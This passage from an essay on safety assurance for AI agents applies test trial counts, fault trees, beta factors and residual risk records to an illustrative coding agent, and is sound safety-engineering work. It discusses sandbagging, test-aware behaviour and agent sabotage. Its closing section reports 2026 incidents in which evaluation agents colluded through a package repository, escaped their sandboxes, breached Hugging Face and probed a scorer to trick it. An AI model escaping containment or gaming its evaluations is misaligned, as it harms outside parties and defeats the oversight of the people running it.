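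| Restore service without failed servers | R-5: rollback works while the service is down | Head of service reliability | None yet | None yet |

The last row has no test because the rollback tool still depends on the service, according to the log's status entry. Until the company fixes that, a pass on R-4 would be weak evidence if the test copy ran the tool on healthy servers.

A dangerous change causes a severe outage only if all four barriers miss it. If they fail independently, the probability is

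0.10 × 0.20 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.0001

or 1 in 10,000, half of what the target allows. With one dangerous change a year, the company would expect 0.0001 severe outages a year. The margin covers up to two dangerous changes a year. At the mean estimate of 2.35, the expected frequency would be 0.000235, slightly over the target, so the company would need to tighten a barrier or find evidence for a lower estimate.

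No standard sets this division, so the company must choose limits that it has the resources to test and that each barrier can plausibly meet. It gives the reviewer the loosest limit because people miss things when they read changes all day. It still needs the reviewer, because the other three barriers together would let through 5 in 10,000.

### Counting failure-free trials

If a barrier misses a share p of dangerous changes, the chance that it catches n in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the miss rate is below its limit, testers choose the smallest n for which a barrier exactly at the limit would catch all n at most 5% of the time.

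| What the company tests | Limit | Trials with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| Automated checks | 10% | 29 |
| Human review | 20% | 14 |
| Staged rollout | 5% | 59 |
| Automatic rollback | 10% | 29 |
| Whole chain | 2 in 10,000 | About 15,000 |

A barrier that is only slightly better than its limit will often fail the test. An automated check that misses 5% of dangerous changes meets the 10% requirement, but it has only a 23% chance of catching all 29. The company could allow one miss if it ran 46 trials, but it would have to choose that rule before seeing any results. If it repeated the 29 trials until the check passed, a check that missed 10% would have about a one in five chance of passing within five attempts.

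Testing the four barriers separately, each at 95% confidence, takes 131 trials, but this does not give 95% confidence that all four conclusions are true. To get that, the company could test each barrier at 98.75% confidence. This raises the total to 190 trials, still little more than 1% of the 15,000 needed to test the whole chain.

This saving depends on the barriers being independent. The multiplication works only if a change that gets past one barrier is no more likely than any other dangerous change to get past the next. That condition fails if a reviewer relaxes after seeing that the automated check has passed, or if one cause defeats several barriers at once (a common-cause failure).

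The company could avoid assuming that the barriers fail independently by testing each one only on changes that had passed all the earlier ones. But if every barrier were exactly at its limit, only 1 in 1,000 dangerous changes would reach automatic rollback. Testing rollback 29 times would then take about 29,000 planted changes, more than testing the whole chain would. Testing each barrier separately takes fewer planted changes, but the company then has to support its claim of independence by other means.

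It helps to build an automated check separately from the coding agent it guards. In interviews for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), a participant who works on telecoms infrastructure argued that guardrails and the AI they guard should come from separate AI systems. This resembles the old rule that developers should not test their own software. If the coding agent wrote its own check, one misunderstanding could produce both a dangerous change and a check that accepts it. Carlucci and colleagues describe a slower version of this problem, in which an agent's code, documentation and tests gradually become the reference against which people judge its later work.

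Two models that learned from similar data may make the same mistakes, so building them separately does not prove they are independent. Bloomfield and Rushby think adding a separately developed component probably makes a system much safer, but adds less to confidence in its safety because the size of the benefit is hard to establish.

### Making a frontier AI constraint testable

Carlucci and colleagues derived 24 constraints for a frontier company's coding agent, three for each of their eight hazards. One hazard is that the safeguards do not match the actual capabilities or autonomy of the deployed model. The first constraint requires safeguards that match or exceed the model's capabilities and autonomy "at all times". The second requires the system to detect any mismatch and then strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. The third requires a halt if losses have occurred, followed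 by an audit of everything the model did during the mismatch, repairs, and no restart until someone has validated the safeguards.

These are sensible aims, but a tester would not know what to measure. The company with the coding agent would have to replace the general terms with decisions of its own, such as these invented ones:

| Term in the constraint | Decision for the coding agent |
|---|---|
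| Capabilities | The model's ability to write dangerous changes that get past the barriers |
| Autonomy | The settings it may edit and the number of steps it may take without approval |
| Match or exceed | Every barrier stays within its limit on dangerous changes that this model version wrote |
| At all times | Test before a new version may submit changes, and again whenever its tools or permissions change |
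| Detect the mismatch | The head of service reliability tracks how many faults the reviewers find after the automated check has passed |
| Restrict the model | The on-call engineer can remove its access to service-wide settings without asking a manager |

The first constraint then becomes the requirement that no new model version may submit changes until all four barriers have met their limits, at 95% confidence, on dangerous changes written by that version. An auditor can check this from records.

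A test records what the model did with particular prompts and tools, but the model's actual ability may be greater. The company can have skilled people try hard to draw out the model's best performance, and it can set stricter limits than the calculation requires, but it still will not know how much ability the tests missed.

Carlucci and colleagues link their hazards to constraints and unsafe control actions, and the unsafe control actions to loss scenarios. They link the hazard of mismatched safeguards to a safety team shutting the model down too late, but not to the team never shutting it down, which looks like an oversight. They don't link any of these to tests, which is reasonable for a study of a generic company with no real system to test.

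Another of their constraints can't be tested as written. It requires the time taken to detect a problem and intervene to be shorter than the agent's "operational velocity", but a duration can't be compared with a speed. A usable version would require the time needed to stop a change to be shorter than the time before that change does damage.

### Evaluations that verify no requirement

A complete set of records lets a reader trace any test to the requirement it checks. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* found that DeepMind described its evaluations in detail but did not connect them to safety requirements or set confidence levels for them. Suppose a model solves three of ten tasks that test whether it can evade oversight. Without a requirement, nobody can say whether three is a pass or whether ten tasks are enough.

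Part of the cause is that developers usually build and test a general-purpose model before anyone has settled all its uses. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that hazards and safety requirements depend on the setting, so the companies that build applications have to work them out. They also suggest that model developers study some representative applications in detail. Not knowing the setting is a weaker excuse for internal deployment, the subject of DeepMind's case, because the developer also uses the model. The developer knows, or can find out, which tools the model will have and who will supervise it.

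Capability thresholds are defined by what a model can do, so developers naturally build tests of those abilities. The results may help them decide when to add safeguards but do not show whether those safeguards work.

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish the measured claim, which a test supports directly, from the useful claim that people want to infer from it. For example, the measured claim might be that the model failed a set of stealth tasks, and the useful claim might be that it could not sabotage the company undetected. Inferring the useful claim from the measured one requires an argument that the tasks capture the relevant ability and that the results are robust and carry over to deployment.

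The external reviewers weighed DeepMind's evidence on each of these points by asking how much more likely the results would be if the claim were true than if it were false. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks such ability in deployment. They did not put numbers on these judgements because the likelihoods were too subjective and the tests overlapped.

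An evaluation that isn't tied to a requirement can still be useful for exploration. If one shows that the coding agent can edit its own monitoring rules, the company should add that to the hazard log and write a requirement to prevent it.

### How far black-box testing can go

A black-box test judges a system by its outputs alone. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue that such tests cannot support the very low failure probabilities that critical systems need. By their rule of thumb, n hours without a failure justify confidence in only about n more. The rule is based on the fact that, if every failure probability seemed equally plausible at the start, a system that has survived n trials has roughly an even chance of surviving another n. It would take about 115,000 years of failure-free testing to support aviation's limit of one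 catastrophic failure in a billion hours.

Running many copies of a system at once shortens the time needed to test for rare failures. An automotive engineer interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* works to a target of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, or one failure per 100 million hours on average. A fleet of 100,000 cars in constant use would accumulate that many hours in about six weeks. But a serious failure would happen on public roads, and each software update would cast doubt on whether the earlier hours still apply.

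The company with the coding agent expects one dangerous change a year, so it would need about 15,000 years to collect enough trials of the whole chain from its real work. It can instead test the chain by planting changes, but only if these resemble the dangerous changes the agent would make.

More testing of the same kind will not close gaps this large. Bloomfield and Rushby write that critical systems need failure rates orders of magnitude lower than everyday systems, so they need different development methods. They conclude that random testing, robustness checks and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) give very low confidence in machine-learning components. They recommend adding a guard, a simpler component that checks the model's behaviour while it runs and that engineers can assure much more strongly.

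A guard suits tasks where checking a result is easier than producing it. Nuclear engineers can protect a reactor by monitoring a few quantities, such as temperature, pressure and flow, without modelling every detail of the core. Automatic rollback similarly monitors the service's error rates and works without an explanation of why the agent made a change. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue that assurance should concentrate on using AI safely within a larger system, and object to the growing focus on making the AI itself safe.

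The statistical argument doesn't rule out all testing, since twenty-nine trials can support a claim as modest as a 10% limit well enough. Guards also have limitations. A crashing server raises an alarm within minutes, but an agent that gives a company subtly bad research advice produces no error rate for a guard to monitor, so adding a guard leaves the hardest part of the problem unsolved for that kind of work.

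### When the test differs from the job

The trial counts are valid only if the planted changes are a fair sample of the dangerous changes that will reach the barriers. Engineers tend to plant faults they can imagine, and the automated check probably covers many of those already. Past incidents and faults that reviewers caught by luck would make better test material. The reviewers must also treat the planted changes as ordinary work. If 14 odd-looking changes arrive in one afternoon, the reviewers will probably read each one more carefully than usual.

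A language model may also recognise a test and behave differently. The external reviewers object that DeepMind offered no proof that its model had not sandbagged, or deliberately performed below its ability. They also point out that DeepMind claimed the model lacked dangerous abilities altogether, but observed its behaviour only in specific tasks. More trials would not answer either objection. If a model acts differently whenever it recognises a test, 15,000 trials without a failure are evidence only of how it behaves in tests.

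The example's barrier tests avoid part of this difficulty because they measure the barriers and don't rely on the agent's good behaviour, except that each new model version must write the dangerous changes used in the tests. If a model held back, it would write clumsy faults that are easy to catch, and the automated check would look better than it is. The company should therefore have people and an unrelated model write some of the changes, and compare how many from each source get through.

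### Evidence from design, process and experience

Airliners enter service without 115,000 years of testing, so much of the confidence in their safety must come from other evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby address this statistical problem by combining evidence about the design with operating experience. Suppose careful analysis of the staged-rollout software makes engineers 90% confident that it contains no fault that could let a dangerous change spread. After n uses without failure, the chance of another n without failure is then at least 97%, even on the worst assumption about how often the software would fail if it did contain such a fault. Without that prior confidence, the chance would be about 50%.

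They also describe bootstrapping, in which a period of successful operation supports confidence in the next. The company's agent could begin by editing settings for single servers, where a mistake does little damage. A clean record there would help justify somewhat wider permissions, although faults in service-wide settings might look quite different.

The calculation works only if the 90% is justified. Engineers usually justify such confidence by understanding how the software works in every circumstance, which Bloomfield and Rushby say is seldom possible for learned behaviour. The company might reach that confidence for the staged rollout or for an automated check written as ordinary code, but it has no comparable basis for confidence in the agent or in an automated check that is itself a language model.

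Process evidence covers how people built and managed the system, including records of who approved changes and how the developer investigated failures, and descriptions of training, such as OpenAI's list of training practices. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* argues that evaluations of the finished product cannot justify deploying an AI system that could cause severe harm, and that industries such as aviation and nuclear power never rely on product tests alone. This is a good reason to ask for the records, but it does not establish how much a particular practice lowers the failure rate. Critics of safety integrity levels make the same complaint about lists of development techniques, and researchers have even less experience linking training practices to failures in service.

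The company can learn more about the automated check from its daily work. Over several months, it could compare the faults that the check caught with those that the check passed but a reviewer found. A high share of misses would be a strong warning that the check does not meet its 10% limit, but a low share would not prove that it does, because ordinary faults are probably easier to catch than the rare ones that could bring down the whole service. The company would have to restart the comparison for each new model version, which may make different mistakes.

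## Fault trees, shared failures and the risk that remains

Testing the four barriers gives the company a miss rate for each. The company then has to work out how often a dangerous change would get past all four, which engineers usually do with a fault tree. The earlier multiplication, which came to 1 in 10,000, was a very small fault tree. That result is based on the assumption that the barriers fail independently, and the agent meets its target only if this is almost exactly true.

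### Drawing the tree

Engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories introduced fault trees in 1962, according to *Quantum Fault Trees and Minimal Cut Sets Identification* (2024). An analyst begins with the top event, the unwanted outcome the tree explains, and works back to its immediate causes. The causes are joined to the outcome by a gate, which is an AND gate if all of them must happen to produce the outcome and an OR gate if any one is enough. The analyst then looks for the causes of each cause, and stops at basic events, which need no further breakdown.

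NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) tells analysts to take the smallest possible step each time when tracing a failure to its causes. If a device gives no output, either the device has failed or it received no input. An analyst who goes straight to the missing input leaves the device's own failure out of the tree. The handbook also reports that analysts make trees too deep more often than too shallow. A valve, for example, has over a hundred parts, and hardly any of them have failure data. Splitting the coding agent's misreading of a task into reasoning steps would be a similar mistake, because nobody has failure rates for those steps.

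The coding agent's tree, with illustrative figures, looks like this:

- Severe outage caused by the agent's change (AND)
  - The agent submits a dangerous change: one a year
  - All four barriers miss it (AND)
    - Automated checks pass it: 0.10
    - The second engineer approves it: 0.20
    - Staged rollout lets it spread: 0.05
    - Automatic rollback comes too late (OR): about 0.10
      - The rollback tool is not working: 0.05
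      - The monitor notices the fault too late: 0.05

For independent events A and B, the gates follow two formulas:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

P(A or B) = 1 − (1 − P(A)) × (1 − P(B))

The OR gate for rollback gives 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.0975, just inside the barrier's 10% limit. Adding the two probabilities would give 0.10, which is slightly too high because it counts twice the cases where both events happen. Using the 0.10 limit for rollback and multiplying through the AND gates gives 0.0001 severe outages a year, the same as before and half the target.

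Engineers also reduce the tree to its minimal cut sets. A cut set is a combination of basic events that causes the top event, and it is minimal if every event in it is necessary. This tree has two minimal cut sets, which both contain the dangerous change and the failures of the checks, the engineer and the rollout. One also includes the broken rollback tool, and the other includes the late monitor. If a minimal cut set had only one event, that event alone could cause the outage. Stamatelatos and colleagues also tell analysts to watch for sets of similar events, such as the failure of several identical valves, because one manufacturing defect could cause them all at once.

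Stamatelatos and colleagues call it bad practice to build the tree from an existing FMEA, which works forwards from the parts. An FMEA entry for the automated checks would record that a missed fault can lead to an outage, but not that three other barriers must also fail. The FMEA is still useful for checking the finished tree, which should include every failure that the FMEA connects to the outage.

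### When one cause defeats every barrier

Now suppose that 1% of dangerous changes defeat all four barriers through a shared cause. The service's documentation might be wrong about how a setting behaves under heavy traffic, and the agent, the reviewer and the people who wrote the checks and set the alarms might all have relied on it. The tree needs a new OR gate, because the barriers can now fail either separately or together:

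1 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001) = 0.0101

That is about one severe outage a century, roughly 50 times the target. The result depends almost entirely on the shared fraction:

| Dangerous changes that defeat all four barriers together | Severe outages a year | Compared with the target |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0001 | Half |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.00011 | Just over half |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0002 | Equal |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0011 | 5.5 times |
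| 1 in 100 | 0.0101 | 50 times |

The shared fraction therefore has to stay below about 1 in 10,000. If the company's estimate of one dangerous change a year is ten times too high, a shared fraction of 1% still gives about five times the target.

The shared cause adds a minimal cut set with only two events, the dangerous change and the shared cause, and this cut set now accounts for 99% of the risk. An event's risk reduction worth is how much the risk would fall if that event never happened. Eliminating the shared cause would bring the risk back to 0.0001. A reviewer who caught every dangerous change except when the shared cause was present would only reduce it from 0.0101 to 0.0100, and a fifth barrier with the same weakness would also fail in that 1% of cases. The company would do better to take away the agent's permission to edit the riskiest settings, because every cut set contains a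 dangerous change. If the agent made one dangerous change in 50 years instead of one a year, the company would roughly meet its target with its existing barriers.

The barrier tests could easily miss this problem. Even if 1% of dangerous changes could defeat all four barriers, there would be a 27% chance that the 131 planted changes included none of them. If one was included, the test would show only that a single barrier had missed it. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 10,000 dangerous changes defeat all four barriers, testers would need to send about 30,000 of them through all four, twice as many as for the test of the whole chain.

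A single cause of failure shared by two barriers can be enough to push the frequency above the target. If the second engineer approves whatever the checks have passed, the review adds no protection, and the frequency rises to 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.0005 a year.

### The beta factor

Common-cause failures undo the benefit of having spare parts, and the nuclear industry has done much of the work on modelling them. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, trace the first guidelines to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. The most common model uses a single number, the beta factor (β), which is the fraction of a component's failures whose cause also brings down its counterparts. If n similar components each fail with probability p, then

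P(all fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

Stamatelatos and colleagues give the example of three components that each fail 1 time in 1,000. If they fail independently, all three fail together 1 time in a billion. With a beta factor of 1%, they fail together about 1 time in 100,000, or 10,000 times as often.

Their 1% is a share of component failures, whereas the 1% in the coding agent example is a share of all dangerous changes. The company converts a beta factor to a share of all dangerous changes by multiplying it by the barrier's miss rate. Staged rollout misses 5% of dangerous changes, so a shared fraction of 1% corresponds to a beta factor of 20%, meaning that a fifth of its misses have a shared cause. To meet the target, its beta factor would have to be below 0.2%.

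That would be very low by industrial standards. Instrumentation Tools, a trade website, reports that many process plants use beta factors of 1% to 5% for approved, well-installed devices, and that poor practice can make the figure much higher. With those values, the coding agent would cause severe outages at 3 to 13 times the target rate. Its beta factor might be lower, because the four barriers differ from each other far more than two pressure sensors do. But the beta-factor model assumes similar components, so applying it to software and an engineer is questionable. More elaborate versions, such as the alpha-factor model, use separate numbers for causes that defeat two components, three components and so on, and the company would need data for each number.

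### Where AI systems share causes

Stamatelatos and colleagues list typical sources of common-cause failure in hardware, including a design flaw, a maintenance error and a harsh environment. Each has a counterpart in AI systems. If one copy of a model writes a change and another reviews it, both may misunderstand the same setting, much as two valves can share a design flaw. A monitor built from the same model family as the agent has a similar weakness. An update can change the model behind several safeguards on the same day. Human reviewers can also fail together. A surge of changes overloads all of them at once, so doubling the number of reviewers on each change may add little protection when the company most needs it.

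Safeguards can also weaken together over time. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes "precursor pathways", in which a current model gradually weakens a company's defences before a later model causes harm. A misaligned model might do this deliberately, but it could also happen unintentionally if staff rely too heavily on AI. A fault tree that uses miss rates from the first month of operation would not show this decline.

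When engineers know about a specific dependency, they put it in the fault tree as a separate event. The beta factor accounts for shared causes that nobody has identified. The company already knows that its rollback tool runs on the service it is supposed to repair, so it should model that dependency directly.

### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two language models choose the same wrong answer when both get a question wrong. For 71 models and 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if the models had chosen wrong answers at random. For 349 models and 12,032 questions on a HuggingFace leaderboard, the average was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

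Using a model from a different company reduces shared mistakes less than one might expect. On the HuggingFace data, sharing a company was associated with about 7 percentage points more agreement, and sharing a base architecture with about 8. Even after accounting for these factors, more accurate models agreed more on their mistakes. Two models on Helm, one from Google and one from the company Writer, picked the same wrong answer in 99.87% of the cases where both were wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the models.

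Random guessing is a low baseline for agreement, because a tempting wrong answer would also attract people who had never met. This hardly matters to a safety engineer, since a faulty change that looks right to everyone gets through whatever the reason. The larger problem is that the beta factor depends on how often a second model is wrong when the first one is, while Kim and colleagues' main figures cover only cases where both are wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure closer to what the company needs. Among all pairs of answers in which at least one is wrong, it counts how often the two models give the same wrong answer.

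*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that all 15 models were wrong on 1.6% of the questions. If each model had erred half the time, independently of the others, all 15 would have been wrong on only about 1 question in 33,000. Models that got a question wrong also chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The 1.6% is relevant to the company's barriers because any one of them can stop a change, so a bad change gets through only if they all fail. Some of the 1.6% may come from errors in the answer key, and legal questions differ from configuration changes, but the result still makes the example's 1% seem less far-fetched.

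Language models also make similar errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations between 0.74 and 0.82, where 1 would mean the errors rose and fell exactly together. Removing questions whose answers may have leaked into the training data made almost no difference. The paper cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but the comparison is rough because those figures come from earlier research and a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong at once.

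Shared errors can also distort the tests. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark the answers of others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. If the company let a language model decide which changes were dangerous, it would probably underestimate the miss rate of an automated check built from a similar model.

None of these studies provides a number the company can use in its fault tree, but they show that it is a poor default to assume models fail independently of each other. The company has better grounds for assuming independence between a language model and a barrier that works in a completely different way, such as ordinary software that limits how many servers a change can reach.

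### Recording the risk that remains

The residual risk record compares the remaining risk from each hazard with its target. It should also list the open defeaters, which are specific doubts that would break a step of the safety argument if justified. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* calls a quantitative summary of the remaining risk a standard part of a safety case for a system this critical. DeepMind did not publish one, so the reviewers conclude that the overall remaining risk is unknown, which does not mean it is high.

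For the coding agent, the record might look like this:

| Field | Entry (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Hazard | H-01: a harmful configuration change is live |
| Target | 0.0002 severe outages a year |
| Remaining risk if the barriers are independent | 0.0001 a year |
| Remaining risk if 1% of dangerous changes defeat all four | 0.0101 a year, about 50 times the target |
| Figure used for the decision | 0.0101, until evidence supports a lower shared fraction |
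| Decided by | Risk committee of the company's board |
| Decision | Refused for service-wide settings; the agent may edit single servers while engineers work on the open defeaters |
| Ground | Nobody has shown that the shared fraction is below 1 in 10,000 |

The open defeaters have a table of their own. Each figure assumes that only that one doubt is justified:

| Open defeater | Severe outages a year if it is justified | What would settle it |
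|---|---|---|
| The barriers share a cause | 0.0101 at a shared fraction of 1% | Barriers that rely on different information and methods; tests of the whole chain |
| The rollback tool goes down with the service | 0.001 | Moving the tool to separate servers |
| The agent makes ten dangerous changes a year | 0.001 | A count of dangerous faults that the barriers caught |
| The agent sabotages the service | No estimate | Separate evidence about the agent's behaviour and the barriers |

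The defeaters make each other worse. If the first three were all justified, the company could expect about 0.11 severe outages a year, or one every nine years.

The external reviewers checked every element of DeepMind's argument for defeaters. Two people each took one branch and then criticised each other's work. Their method, called Assurance 2.0, aims for a point at which no credible doubt could change the conclusion. If a company deploys a system before reaching that point, the record should show which doubts it accepted and why.

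The person or body that accepts the risk needs the authority to stop the agent and should not depend on its success. The head of service reliability owns the hazard in the log and knows it best, but would be judging their own team's work, so the example gives the decision to a committee of the board. Customers have no seat on that committee, so the company should at least tell them how much risk it has accepted on their behalf.

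If a risk is below the target and every serious defeater has been resolved, that is a good reason to accept it, although ALARP might still require further reductions. A record without severe outages is a much weaker reason, because at 0.0101 severe outages a year, the company would have a 90% chance of going ten years without one.

Managers may also be tempted to reject the calculation when they dislike the answer. Stamatelatos and colleagues recount that an early estimate for the Apollo programme gave an unacceptably low chance of getting astronauts to the Moon and back. The result discouraged NASA from using quantitative risk analysis, so the agency relied on FMEA and other qualitative methods until after the Challenger accident in 1986.

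### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Nancy Leveson's theory of accidents, the basis of STPA, challenges fault trees more fundamentally. Barrett and colleagues, who draw on it in their study of loss of control, argue that older methods work best when analysts can trace an accident to a broken part in a system that does not learn, but that a system containing AI can become dangerous while every component behaves as intended. In the earlier timeout example, the service collapsed although no component had broken.

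A fault tree can represent that accident. Stamatelatos and colleagues include human and software errors among the possible events and distinguish a broken component from a fault in the state of the system, such as a working pump that starts because someone switched on the power by mistake. Under their "No Miracles Rule", if a component would pass a fault along by working normally, the analyst must assume that it works normally. An analyst could therefore write "the check tests only the format" as a basic event, even though the check is not broken.

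That event is hard to think of. A fault tree contains only the causes that its analysts considered realistic, and they tend to look for parts that fail. Fault trees are also poorly suited to feedback. If the agent's output affects the monitor's alarms and the alarms affect the agent's next step, the analyst has to cut the loop so that no event in the tree causes itself. STPA models these loops, so the company needs both STPA to find the scenarios and a fault tree to calculate how they combine.

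### Failure rates for learned behaviour

*Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (2025) points out that the calculated result depends heavily on the failure models for the basic events, which analysts define separately from the tree. For hardware, they often assume a constant failure rate and take it from past missions, tests of similar parts or, as a last resort, standard handbooks. A language model has no such constant rate, because how often it fails depends on the tasks people give it, and a new version can fail more often, less often or on different tasks.

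This serious problem affects some events in the tree more than others. The company can count faults and use the result until the model version or the mix of tasks changes. The rollout software is ordinary code and should behave more predictably. Sabotage has no steady rate, so the company should leave it out of this calculation.

The company can also find out how much an unreliable number matters by assuming that the event it describes is certain to happen and recalculating the risk. Analysts call the resulting measure the event's risk achievement worth. With independent barriers, an automated check that missed every dangerous change would raise the frequency of severe outages to 0.001 a year, five times the target. If staged rollout never stopped a change from spreading, the frequency would be 0.002 a year, ten times the target. The company should therefore be especially reluctant to let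 a language model decide when a change may spread.

NASA's analysts usually leave out human errors of commission, in which someone does the wrong thing rather than failing to do the right thing, because they cannot bound the range of things a person might do. Most of a coding agent's mistakes are errors of commission. The example avoids this problem by counting all dangerous changes as one event. A frontier developer whose agents do many kinds of work would have to define and count far more kinds of dangerous action.

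### What the tree shows without numbers

Stamatelatos and colleagues stress that a fault tree is a qualitative model that people often quantify. The coding agent's tree shows that an outage requires either four separate failures or one shared cause, and it shows where the rollback tool depends on the service. An engineer can act on both findings before anyone estimates a probability.

A tree also makes it easier to see what an argument has left out. DeepMind argued that a misaligned model would need both top human-level stealth and situational awareness to cause severe harm, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both. In a fault tree, this is an AND gate with two inputs, so showing that the model lacks either one rules out the top event. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* uses the CrowdStrike and Knight Capital failures as counter-examples, since neither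 involved covert behaviour. The tree therefore needs an OR gate at the top and a second branch for ordinary errors, which DeepMind's stealth tests would not rule out.

The inputs to the AND gate may also share a cause. The reviewers point out that developers are trying to improve situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth, such as planning and creativity, because they make a model more useful. If one round of training improved both situational awareness and stealth, the gate's requirement for both would protect people little better than a requirement for one.

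## Keeping the records current: what the incidents of 2026 show

The board's risk committee's decision about the coding agent covered one model version with one set of permissions. If the company installs a new version the next day, the miss rates in the fault tree may be wrong even though every record still looks complete. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports that operators in aviation, rail and nuclear energy maintain a safety case throughout the system's life, and warns that without upkeep even a good case "degrades silently". The reviewers want AI developers to state when a case stops applying and which events oblige them to reassess it, and to update the hazard log and the residual risk record from operating experience.

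### Limits and triggers

DeepMind's safety case covers "immediate successors" of the tested model for four months. The reviewers object that DeepMind did not tie this limit to anything measurable. The case relies on the models lacking certain abilities, some of which developers are trying to improve, so the reviewers want the case to specify what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

A review date alone is a weak safeguard. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI has committed under EU rules to consider at least every six months whether its model reports need updating. It must revise them if further training changes a model's abilities or a new integration raises the risk. These events matter more than the date, because a system can become dangerous well within six months. For the coding agent, the company might adopt these illustrative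 triggers:

| Event | What the company redoes before the agent continues |
|---|---|
| New model version | Estimate of dangerous changes; tests of all four barriers |
| New tool or source of information | System description; STPA of each new command |
| Wider access, such as service-wide settings | Severity rating, fault tree and the committee's decision |
| Surprising behaviour | Causes in the hazard log, once the hazard's owner has explained the behaviour |

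Surprising behaviour is the hardest trigger to define, because an engineer in a hurry can usually find an innocent explanation for it. The company could list some examples in advance, such as any attempt to reach a server unrelated to the task, and let the on-call engineer stop the agent on suspicion.

With traceability, a developer that updates its models every few weeks does not have to repeat the whole analysis each time. For example, a new model version does not affect where the rollback tool runs, so the developer can keep its evidence on that point and repeat only the work that depends on the model.

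Triggers also depend on someone noticing the change. Configuration control means recording which version of each component is in use and allowing no change until someone has checked its effect on the safety records. This matters more for the coding agent than for most systems, because the agent's job is to change settings. If it can edit its own permissions and monitoring rules, it can invalidate its safety case during ordinary work.

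*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes a form of configuration control that OpenAI introduced in November 2026. Every research job that runs AI agents must have a link to an approved safety case. The software that runs the model checks with a central service, Control Room, whether the job may continue. After an instruction to stop a job, the model can produce output for at most another 35 seconds. If Control Room becomes unavailable, every job loses access to the model. OpenAI put the control in this central software because research jobs change too often to carry critical protections themselves. The link shows that someone approved a safety case, but the job may no longer match that case if a researcher has since given the agent another tool.

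### Containment failures at OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit security flaws, with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report, each agent worked in a sandbox isolated from the internet but could install software from an internal package repository. The agents used the repository to exchange messages and exploited a previously unknown flaw in it to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

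METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents joined the exchange and about 700 took part in the attack. Many had tasks that were accidentally impossible. They were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it.

Anthropic disclosed in July and August that misconfigured evaluations had reached real organisations' systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* counts four reported cases. In each, a Claude model reached the internet from an evaluation environment and accessed another party's systems without authorisation. In September, an OpenAI model in training also reached the live internet. It used a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses.

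| Incident | Hazard | Assumption that failed | Record where it belonged |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Agents under test can exchange messages and tools | Separate sandboxes keep agents apart | System description, with the repository as a shared component |
| OpenAI, July | An agent under test can reach the internet | The network controls hold against that agent | Hazard log, with a containment requirement and a test for it |
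| Anthropic | An evaluation environment has a route to outside systems | The environment is closed | Configuration record, with a check before each run |
| OpenAI, September | A model in training can reach the internet | The DNS settings leave no route out | Configuration record, with a repeated test of the whole boundary |

The July failure also had a common cause. The agents used the repository both to make contact with each other and to get out, so one component defeated two barriers. As METR understands it, the repository's makers had not explicitly designed it to keep different users' activity apart. A fault tree with the repository under both branches would have shown this dependency.

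A reassessment rule based on model size could have missed the change in risk. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the research model that did most of the damage as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved. METR calls the research model "highly-persistent", and OpenAI lists persistence among the conditions behind the incident. The company with the coding agent should therefore count any retrained model as a new version, even if its size and name stay the same.

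### Nine weeks of near misses

OpenAI's report describes several near misses, which are events that could have led to harm but did not. On 8 May, an agent that could not complete its task tried and failed to reach the internet through the repository. By 26 May, other agents had succeeded, and around that time an internal team saw both the messages and the forbidden internet access.

On 27 June, staff following up a security alert found agents in an ExploitGym run using the repository to pass messages and probe the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. A week later, the agents' activity overloaded the repository, and engineers found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, blocked the vulnerable paths and removed a password that many jobs shared. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and two days later an agent escaped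 through a separate flaw.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) sums up the report by saying that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warning signs. More specifically, staff dealt with individual faults, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. If the May sighting had led to a hazard log entry with an owner, the June alert could have gone to the same person, who would have seen it as a recurrence.

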